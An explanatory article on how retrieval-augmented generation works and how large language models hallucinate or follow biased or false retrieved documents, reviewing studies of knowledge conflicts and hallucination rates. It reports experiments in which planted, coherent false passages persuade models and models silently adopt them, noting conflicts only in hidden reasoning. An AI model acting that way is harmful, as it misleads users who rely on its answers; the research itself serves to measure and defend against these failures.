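# Hallucination and bias in large language models as risks for retrieval-augmented generation

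## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what counts as hallucination or bias in it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model. The system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer. A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. On its own, a model answers from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without any document. That knowledge stops at a certain date and has gaps, which the model often fills with plausible inventions, usually called hallucinations. The main attraction of RAG is that having the right page in the input leaves the model fewer gaps to fill.

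Retrieval-augmented generation still uses language models, though. They now often write the search query, rank the results and read them, as well as write the answer, and they also generated some of the documents.

### One question, step by step

The question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), illustrates the process. A passage about the actor Sala Baker answers it, since it mentions that he played the villain Sauron in the films.

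Before the system can answer questions, the operator has to build an index. Software cuts each document into short chunks and stores them in a searchable form. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. A law firm might do the same with its case files.

The simplest systems search with the user's own words, while others have a language model rewrite them first. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, a survey by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes prompting an existing model to do the rewriting or training one on feedback from the model that writes the answers. Rewriting matters most in conversation. If the user follows up with "and who played him?", those words are useless as a search, and the rewriter has to work out that "him" is Sauron. If it picks the wrong character, the search and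 the answer will be about that character instead.

The retriever then scores passages against the query. The older way is to match words, and the standard formula for it is BM25:

$$\text{score}(d,q)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\,(1-b+b\,|d|/L)}$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times query word $w$ occurs in passage $d$, $\text{IDF}(w)$ is larger for words that few passages contain, $|d|/L$ is the length of the passage relative to the average, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. Rare words add more to the score, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and matches count for less in long passages. BM25 does poorly on the example because "bad guy" never occurs in the Sala Baker passage, while many other passages contain "lord" and "rings".

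A dense retriever avoids this by turning the query and each passage into vectors (long lists of numbers) and comparing the vectors, so "bad guy" and "villain" can match if their vectors are similar. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues ranked a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, one of their five datasets, it did worse than BM25, with 63.2% against 68.8%. They suspect this is partly because annotators wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at the passage and reused its words. Some systems combine both kinds of score.

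Dense retrieval is fast because the system computes all the passage vectors in advance, but this means the retriever never processes the query and a passage together. A reranker does, which makes it slower but usually more accurate, so the system uses it only to reorder the retriever's first results. To assemble the context, the system then takes the best few passages, sometimes has another model shorten or summarize them, and puts them into the generator's input with the question and some instructions. The generator writes the answer, often with citations. In many systems a model generates the citations too, and a citation can point to a passage that doesn't support the sentence it follows.

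All of this fits in one line:

answer = G(prompt, query, R(query, D), K)

The document collection, D, limits what the system can find. The retriever, R, which includes the reranker if there is one, selects a few passages from D based on the query. The generator, G, answers the query using those passages, the operator's instructions in the prompt (such as "use only the passages below"), and its parametric knowledge, K. The operator can change D quickly, but nobody can remove K entirely, because the same parameters hold the model's facts and its ability to read and write.

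### Where it came from and where it runs

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, a paper from Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University. They joined the dense retriever described above to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters (tiny by present standards), and trained the two together. In one version the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a weighted sum over the retrieved documents $z$:

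$$p(y|x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z|x)\;p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

The first factor is the probability the retriever assigns to the document, and the second is the probability the generator assigns to the answer given that document. A ranking error therefore gives a document the wrong weight in the answer. Later systems mostly skip the sum and put all the passages into one input.

The system gave exactly the right answer to 44.5% of the Natural Questions test, against 34.5% for T5, an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval. Human raters compared 452 pairs of quiz clues and found the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain BART clue more factual in 7.1%. These results are for 2020 models and are now of historical value.

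When the system in that paper wrote a clue about Hemingway, the weight on the document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* rose as the title began and flattened after its first word. Plain BART, given only "The Sun", also completed the title. So the system used the document to start the title and knowledge stored in its parameters to finish it, and a reader of the output could not have told where the switch occurred.

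Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, selected 128 highly cited studies published between 2020 and May 2025, with a marked jump in 2024. About 10% were on software engineering and 9% on medicine. The reviewers used a RAG system to extract data from the papers and cross-checked its output because it might invent things or miss the relevant passage. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists applications including medical question answering, legal drafting, educational chatbots and summaries of financial reports. Most people probably encounter RAG as AI search, where a written answer appears above the links or replaces them.

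In the newest form of retrieval-augmented generation, an agent decides when to search, reads the results and searches again. The steps above therefore run many times, and each query depends on how the model interpreted the previous results. Zhou and colleagues list the spread of errors from step to step as one of the open problems of such systems.

### How a dense retriever learns what is relevant

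A dense retriever has to learn from examples which passages are relevant to a question. Karpukhin and colleagues started from two copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One copy turns questions into vectors of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for passages. The similarity of a question and a passage, $\text{sim}(q,p)$, is the dot product of their vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results.

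Each training example has a question $q$, a relevant passage $p^+$ and several irrelevant ones $p^-_1,\dots,p^-_n$. Training makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j}e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

Suppose the relevant passage scores 2 and two irrelevant ones score 1 and 0. The fraction is about 0.67 and the loss about 0.41. If training raises the relevant passage's score to 4, the fraction rises to about 0.94 and the loss falls to about 0.07. The loss depends only on the differences between the scores, which is why the method is called contrastive learning. Over many examples, training moves questions closer to the passages that answer them and further from the rest.

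The choice of irrelevant passages for training matters a good deal. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on 128 questions at a time and, for each question, used the right passages for the other 127 as wrong passages. They also added one "hard negative" per question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. A later review, *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025), reports that using passages from the same batch brought a large improvement, adding one hard negative brought a further improvement, and adding more hard negatives made little difference.

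This procedure does not check whether passages are true. For three of the five datasets, the passage labeled relevant was the one BM25 ranked highest among those containing the answer. Every other passage in the collection counts as irrelevant by default. If the passages labeled relevant share a style as well as a subject, the loss does not prevent the retriever from treating that style as a sign of relevance.

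### Two meanings of hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". This definition works for a chatbot without documents. RAG also requires checking whether the documents support the answer, and an answer can pass one check but fail the other.

Researchers use the technical terms for hallucination inconsistently. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the context. It divides faithfulness hallucinations into "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the context, and "extrinsic" ones, which the context can neither confirm nor refute. Other authors use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data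 or external reality, which is close to the opposite grouping. Two plain terms are safer. An unsupported claim is a statement in the answer that the retrieved or cited documents do not back, whether or not it is true. A factual error is a false statement about the world, whether or not a document supports it.

An experiment by Lewis and colleagues supplies a good example. They asked their system about 82 leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, with questions like "Who is the President of Peru?", using a Wikipedia index from each date. Suppose someone asks that question in December 2018, when the president was Martín Vizcarra:

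| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| The retrieved page backs it | A current page names Vizcarra, and the system answers "Vizcarra" | A page from 2016 names Pedro Pablo Kuczynski, and the system answers "Kuczynski" |
| The retrieved page does not back it | The page describes the presidential palace and names nobody; the system answers "Vizcarra" from parametric knowledge | The same page comes back, and the system answers "Alan García", who left office in 2011 |

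The bottom row holds the unsupported claims and the right-hand column the factual errors. Only one cell is both.

The top right cell is easy to underrate. With the 2016 index, the system named the 2016 office-holder for 70% of the posts and the 2018 office-holder for 4%. Most of its answers were wrong in 2018, but the documents presumably supported them, so a check against sources would have passed them. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) opens its chapter on retrieval and RAG with Charles Babbage's bafflement at people who asked whether his machine would give right answers from wrong figures. The outdated index also creates a knowledge conflict if the generator's training data already names Vizcarra.

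People disagree about whether the bottom left cell, true statements that the retrieved documents don't support, should count as hallucination. Lewis and colleagues report that on Natural Questions their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer, and they present this as an advantage over systems that can only copy out a span of text. That seems fair for trivia. A lawyer or doctor has more reason to object, because they can't tell a true statement without a source from a false one until somebody checks it. This disagreement also means that hallucination rates from different studies can't be compared without knowing whether each study counted unsupported statements (the bottom row) or false ones (the right-hand column). In the quiz-clue comparison, for instance, raters judged whether trusted outside sources would confirm a clue, so the results are little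 evidence of whether the retrieved documents supported it.

### Why models guess at all

In both bottom cells, the context was not sufficient, meaning it did not contain enough for a definite answer, and the system could have abstained, or declined to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* of why models so often answer anyway. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

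"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucination partly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and partly to the tests used to evaluate models. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model can learn, unlike spelling. The paper proves that, for such facts, a model whose probabilities match its training text will err at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear there exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Most tests then reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave any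 credit for abstaining.

In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show the size of the incentive. They had Gemini 3 Pro answer 4,326 short factual questions twice each and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so the safer system would rank lower on an ordinary leaderboard. This is good evidence about what the scores reward, but weaker evidence about how far developers have responded to them, which the experiment did not measure.

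Retrieval makes the first part of the argument much weaker, because a model with the right obituary in its context doesn't need to recall the birthday from training. The second part still holds. According to the 2025 paper, the same grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no answer.

### Two meanings of bias

"Bias" also has two meanings in this literature. Source bias is a retriever's tendency to rank AI-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. Researchers test for it by keeping the content fixed and varying who, or what, wrote it. Social bias is systematically different or stereotyped treatment of groups such as genders, races, religions or ages, and the test is to keep the request fixed and vary the group. Ni and colleagues use the example of a university admissions assistant; if it rates the same application lower under a different name, that is social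 bias, whether a person or a model wrote the files it retrieved.

A system can have either without the other. Source bias belongs to the ranking step, while social bias can come from the ranking, the documents or the generator. Ni and colleagues warn that errors and biases from several stages can compound and become hard to trace. A model's own can enter at four points:

- Query: a model that rewrites the question can put a wrong name or a false assumption into it, and the retriever will then find passages to match.
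- Ranking: the retriever or reranker can prefer passages for their style or origin, or push the one that holds the answer below the cut-off.
- Reading: the generator can misread the context, override it with parametric knowledge, or guess where the context has no answer.
- Document collection: D can contain text that a model wrote, errors included, and the system will retrieve and cite it like any other page.

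## Why does a model make things up when it has been given documents?

A model's answer can be wrong even when the retriever has supplied several pages on the right subject. The pages may lack the needed fact, the model may misread them, or they may contradict each other or the model's parametric knowledge.

These causes are hard to tell apart from the model's answer alone. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that retrieves a page repeating the misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "yes" may have read the page correctly, while one that answers "no" may have detected the error or may have ignored the page and answered from memory, which would be worrying if the page had been right.

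### When the answer isn't in the documents

The obvious suspect is missing information. To measure how much of the problem it explains, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, needed a definition of "enough information" that works without knowing the right answer. For a question $Q$ and a context $C$:

$$(Q,C)\text{ is sufficient}\iff\text{some answer }A'\text{ is plausible for }Q\text{ given the information in }C$$

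A plausible answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place, but it need not be the right one, so a page with a false birthplace still counts as sufficient context. The definition is strict about inference, though. If the context contains only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is insufficient for the question of where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Ambiguous context is also insufficient unless other text resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille does.

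Joren and colleagues labeled 115 question-context pairs by hand according to whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, classified 93% of them correctly. They then used it to classify 452 questions from FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time, and 500 each from Musique and HotpotQA, many of which require combining facts from several passages. The context was insufficient for 55.4% of the Musique questions, even though the passages come with the dataset.

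The large models in the study, all from 2024, often gave a wrong answer in these cases when they should have abstained. Adding documents also made them abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents did answer many of the questions. Joren and colleagues suspect that the rest occurs because having any context at all makes the models more confident, but they didn't test this directly.

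The same models were right in 35–62% of the cases with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes/no questions. For others, the documents supplied part of the answer and the model filled in the rest from parametric knowledge. One question asked which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series, and the context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles. Joren and colleagues think that most of the correct answers came from facts the models already had, though the models got some questions right only with the documents. All of these answers are true, but the documents don't fully support them. A system that always abstained on insufficient context would lose them, so Joren and colleagues combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence when deciding whether to answer.

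Irrelevant passages can themselves cause errors. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave each model a single irrelevant passage with questions it had already answered consistently from memory. ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72% of the time, which is sensible if the task is to answer from the evidence, and gave an irrelevant answer 18.2% of the time. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time. Both models are from 2023, and their results differ so much that neither figure is much of a guide to how a newer system would behave.

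### When the answer is there and the model still gets it wrong

Better retrieval can't remove all the errors, because models also answer wrongly when the context is sufficient. In the study by Joren and colleagues, models usually did this more often than they abstained. Sometimes the model failed to combine facts from different passages or to do the arithmetic. In other cases the document disagreed with the dataset's answer key, so the study counted an answer faithful to the document as a hallucination. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of the error in a substantial number of cases.

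Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, collected questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, then asked them again with a real document that contained the right answer. Averaged over six datasets, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B corrected themselves about 77% of the time and repeated the old wrong answer about 2% of the time. In the other 21% or so, they gave a different wrong answer. That figure probably overstates the error rate on ordinary questions, because the models had already failed these questions once and another model did the scoring, but it is still high given that every document contained the right answer.

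Hypothetical wording can trigger some misreadings. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, wrote very short texts about invented things, so the models had no stored knowledge of them. Given "Zorg is a stew" and asked what Zorg is, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral were almost always right. Given "Zorg could have been a stew" or "If Zorg were a stew", they should have abstained, but they often answered. When the texts were about real things, the same constructions also made the models rely more on stored knowledge. Medical guidance and court judgments contain many sentences like these. The models tested are old, and newer ones may well do better on texts this simple.

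A model can also add things when nothing is missing and nothing conflicts. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2024) gave nine models up to 50 simple facts about a topic from Wikipedia, followed by a request such as "With this information, tell me about Boeing 717". Given four facts about the plane's engines and seating, GPT-4o wrote a short description and added that the plane holds up to 117 passengers, which was not among the facts. Even with 30 or more facts in the context, about a third of the sentences in the answers had no basis there, so a reader can't assume that an answer only summarizes the documents. Many of the additions were true, and the request didn't forbid them, so the result shows what the models do by default.

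### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Studies of knowledge conflict have reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the right answer in a passage with another name, date or number and asked the question again. The seven models in that study ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata (2026) in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. Xie and colleagues, however, reported that models followed the false text in about 96% of cases.

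Xie and colleagues tried both methods on the same models, which let them explain the difference. An entity swap changes the answer but leaves the surrounding text unchanged. In their example, a sentence describes Washington, D.C. as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument, and the swap replaces the city's name with London. The monument and the country still point to Washington, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." For the other method, they had ChatGPT write a false passage from scratch. One such passage names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites a royal palace and a government website as support, and contains nothing that points to Paris.

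They measured the result with the memorization ratio,

$$M_R=\frac{f_m}{f_m+f_c}$$

where $f_m$ is the number of times the model gave its own earlier answer and $f_c$ the number of times it gave the one in the false text. With two coherent passages against it and none in its favor, ChatGPT had a ratio of 3.7% and GPT-4 one of 8.9%. So the older finding that models cling to what they learned seems to be largely a finding about clumsy forgeries. Longpre and colleagues had noticed something similar themselves. When they replaced a number with a word, on questions resembling the training data, the model gave its original answer at least 83% of the time. They suggested that models might be partly robust to attacks with obviously false answers.

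Kortukov and colleagues gave models real documents in cases where the models' own answers were wrong. The models kept their wrong answers in only 0.1–6.2% of these cases, depending on the model and dataset. This is a better outcome than the Néma result, but in both cases the model does much the same thing, which is to follow a coherent text. That helps only if the text is true, and the model often has little basis for judging whether it is.

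Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, argue that a fair test has to include both situations, because a model that ignored every document would never copy a false one. With $r(q)$ for the model's answer from memory and $r(q|c)$ for its answer given context $c$, they define two error rates:

$$\text{context bias}=P\big(r(q|c)\text{ wrong}\mid c\text{ wrong},\,r(q)\text{ right}\big)$$

$$\text{prior bias}=P\big(r(q|c)\text{ wrong}\mid c\text{ right},\,r(q)\text{ wrong}\big)$$

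The study's 1,294 questions cover drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. When only the document was right, GPT-4o adopted its answer 90% of the time. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o still adopted the document's answer 61% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus did so 31% of the time. The size of the document's error mattered. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg in the study's source, and GPT-4o's answer from memory was 20 mg. GPT-4o answered 45 mg when the dose in the document was changed to 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when it was changed to 300 mg. The models were also more likely to adopt the document's answer when they had assigned a low probability to their own. These tendencies are sensible, but they protect against absurd errors much better than against believable ones, and a believable wrong dose is arguably more dangerous.

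### Current models still follow false documents

The models in those studies are all from 2024 or earlier. Jeripity Venkata tested five newer ones on 450 questions about films, authors and similar facts, placing one false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" before the question. (The director was Gus Trikonis.) In a second version, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In a third, on 100 of the questions, the instructions warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer:

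| Model | False sentence, then question | After the model had already answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The first column is less alarming than it looks, partly because GPT-5.5 could answer only 62% of these questions without help, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that would have been wrong anyway. A model may also reasonably accept what a user states before asking about it. But the rate hardly fell for facts about very well-known subjects, where Claude and GPT-5.5 both followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time.

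The last column is more informative. The commercial models often had the right answer available and could use it if the prompt asked them to. When told to answer only from the document, all five followed the false sentence every time. Operators of RAG systems commonly give this kind of instruction to prevent unsupported claims. It seems to work, but the model then follows the page even when the page is false.

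How firmly a model keeps to its own answer depends on the fact. In the second version of the test, GPT-5.5 dropped its own answer on 94.6% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are less likely to accept the context on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that this is the best predictor of resistance. That is unfortunate, because changing facts are a main reason to use retrieval. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect in his own data, using the number of edits to an item in Wikidata (an open database of facts) as the measure. But his questions were mostly about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film, so the two results may be compatible.

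Longer false documents have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues altered the context of 2,250 questions by swapping names, shifting dates, inserting contradictions or adding distracting evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly, and three Claude models between 76.0% and 79.4%. Gemini had also written the alterations, which may partly explain its lower score. Without any documents it scored only 44.7%, so the altered texts presumably still contained a good deal of useful information. In a deliberately extreme test, in which the context asserted a popular misconception, accuracy fell to 15.0%.

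Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) probably provide the best current evidence in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, because they first checked that the models knew the correct answers. They used 86 exam-style questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, could answer correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, they had a language model write a plausible document supporting a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test on these questions and two older collections, the models mostly chose the document's answer, except on one older collection with blatantly false claims.

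Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Luo and colleagues found that silent adoption, where the model follows the document without comment, was more common than flagged adoption, where it points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. Gemini and the two open models also mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Most interfaces hide the reasoning, so users wouldn't learn of a conflict mentioned only there. None of the models had a system prompt, and it is still unclear how much a good one would help.

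### What makes a document persuasive

Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet, and had the models rate how plausible each document was. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents and about a quarter of the most plausible. As in the olanzapine example, the warnings are concentrated on the errors a reader would be most likely to catch alone. It isn't clear how well the models' ratings match what an expert would find plausible.

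Luo and colleagues presented the same false claim in three formats that differed in apparent authority: a social media post, an encyclopedia article and a scientific article. Four of the five models went along with the task at roughly the same rate in every format. Claude Sonnet 5 became more reluctant as the format became more formal, perhaps because the formal versions contained more invented detail for it to object to. In all five models, though, formal documents made it harder to tell which statements in the response came from the document and which came from the model.

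Confident wording in a document may also affect whether a model follows it. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study in which assertive phrasing made models follow the context more, and a 2025 study that found almost no such correlation in real documents. The second result is a reason for caution about the whole literature, since most of these experiments use synthetic texts. Researchers can vary one feature of a synthetic text and hold the rest fixed, but in real documents the confident pages may also be longer or more relevant.

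A model can stick to a wrong answer from memory because that answer appears in a document, even when the document as a whole contradicts it. In one example from the study by Kortukov and colleagues, a passage describes a Super Bowl halftime show that Coldplay headlined with Beyoncé as a guest. A model that had wrongly answered "Beyoncé" from memory tended to keep that answer after reading the passage. Across the datasets and models, a model was 1 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer if the answer appeared somewhere in the text. To test the cause, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer to the prompt under the label "Unrelated text". On one dataset, this raised the share of cases in which Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer from 1.4% to 12.5%.

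### When the documents disagree with each other

The pages a search returns don't always agree. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, took questions that have a single factual answer, retrieved the top ten Google results for each, and asked annotators whether the results supported more than one answer. They did for about 25% of the questions. For example, the results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album suggested 2011, 2003 and the end of the 2010s. Almost 40% of "how" questions had conflicting results. The 25% is a rough figure, because only one annotator judged each question and agreement with an expert check was moderate. It also includes cases where pages answer a slightly different question.

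Liu and colleagues asked the annotators why they had picked an answer. The most common reason was that most of the pages supported it, followed by trust in the source and the annotator's own common sense. Relatively few chose an answer because it was the most recent. Three models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, did substantially worse on questions with conflicting results.

Models also tend to go with the majority, but they give extra weight to pages that support their own answer. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time when one passage supported it and one opposed it, and 50% of the time when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. ChatGPT kept its answer less often, at 43% and 30%. In the one-against-one test, the model had written the supporting passage itself, so part of the effect could be a preference for its own text. Either way,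 one page that repeats the model's mistake can undo much of the benefit of retrieving a correct one.

### Long contexts and the position of the answer

More pages can bring more conflicts, and they bring more answers only up to a point. When Joren and colleagues lengthened the context from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), the share of questions with enough context to answer them rose modestly. Extending it to 10,000 made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each question and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus became less accurate overall, although they also copied the false document less.

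The position of a passage can also matter. Models can make poor use of information in the middle of a long input, a problem usually called "lost in the middle" after a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. Tao and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in models from the same year. With fewer than ten facts in the context, GPT-4o drew on all parts equally. With 25 or more, it favored the first quarter and neglected the second half more than the middle. But the facts were in the order of a Wikipedia article, which usually opens with the main points. A person writing a short description would favor the first quarter too, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o chose those facts for their position or their importance.

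Xie and colleagues swapped the order of two passages in 2023, and the effect differed so much between models that it's hard to call it a single bias. Llama 2 7B kept its own answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 83% when it came last. Google's PaLM 2 also favored whatever came last, while ChatGPT slightly favored what came first. For GPT-4, the order made a difference of less than two points. A retriever normally puts its best match first, so a model like Llama 2 could end up favoring a weaker match, while for one like GPT-4 the ranking would hardly matter. These models are all obsolete, so an operator who cares about order would do better to test the model in use than to rely on this literature.

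### What happens inside the network

Some researchers have looked for the parts of the network responsible, and two kinds of component matter here. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the input to the one the model is working on, so they can copy from the context. Feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to hold much of the model's stored knowledge.

*ReDeEP*, a 2025 paper by Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues, traces unsupported claims to both attention heads and feed-forward layers. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, some heads that should copy from the context fail to retain information from it while the model writes, and some feed-forward layers add so much stored knowledge that it overrides the context. On this account, a model can attend to the right sentence and still write something else. The paper supports this explanation with interventions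 as well as correlations.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a model's components don't have fixed jobs, so an operator can't simply turn the "memory" parts down. They gave Gemma 2B, a small open model, false statements about capital cities and switched off one attention head at a time. They picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer after a simple entity swap. When they used a coherent false paragraph instead, removing either of two of these heads lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13 respectively. The difference between swaps and coherent texts therefore shows up inside the network as well as in its answers.

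Combining interventions didn't work reliably either. With coherent false texts, the model assigned its stored answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most effective component raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues think this is because changing an early component alters the input to later ones. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes that adjusting a single head may not steer a model reliably toward either source. The experiments on individual heads used one small model and one type of fact, so they are much better evidence against a simple division of labor than for any particular alternative.

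## How often do answers based on retrieved documents contain unsupported claims?

Published rates range from under 1% to well over half. Much of this spread comes from what the researchers counted as an error, how hard their questions were, and which model checked the answers, though the systems also differ.

### Why one system can have several rates

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The rate per claim is 5%. The chance that the answer contains at least one unsupported claim is much higher:

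$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 0.40$$

If 5% of a system's claims are unsupported and errors are independent, about 40% of its ten-claim answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. With twenty claims per answer, that rises to 64%, so a model can look worse per answer simply because it writes more. The per-claim rate matters most to someone looking up a single date, while a lawyer who intends to file the whole text needs the per-answer rate.

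Unsupported claims probably cluster in particular answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, and 58.1% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. An overview made about 13 claims on average. If errors were independent, about 22% of overviews of that length would have none, but 41.9% of all the overviews had none. Variation in length explains some of the difference, and the rest suggests clustering. In 205 of the 7,491 overviews, fewer than half the claims had support.

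The rate also depends on which documents count as support. When the page cited after a sentence does not support it, another page may, either one cited elsewhere in the answer or one the system retrieved but never cited. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports a substantial number of both cases in chat assistants that search the web. Checking only the attached citation will therefore find more unsupported claims than checking everything the system retrieved.

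Researchers don't agree on how to treat expressions of doubt either. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. In RAG studies, this choice affects how abstention is scored. Most benchmarks count "I don't know" as an error, which rewards guessing. If a study excludes such answers instead, a system can improve its hallucination rate by declining hard questions.

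### Summarizing a supplied document

Unsupported claims are easiest to measure when the tester gives the model a document to summarize, because there is no search step and any such claim comes from the generator. The best-known such test is the leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells RAG software and tools to detect and correct hallucinations. Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage, not its own knowledge, and to infer nothing. Its detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. It excludes refusals, but Vectara also publishes how often each model answered.

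On the original set of about 1,000 articles, the top models had become hard to tell apart. An August 2025 copy of the table, kept by Ecosyste.ms, lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7% and OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 0.8%, a difference of about one summary. Vectara, which designed and scored the test, has its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, just below them at 0.9%. The articles were mostly short, with a median of about 217 words.

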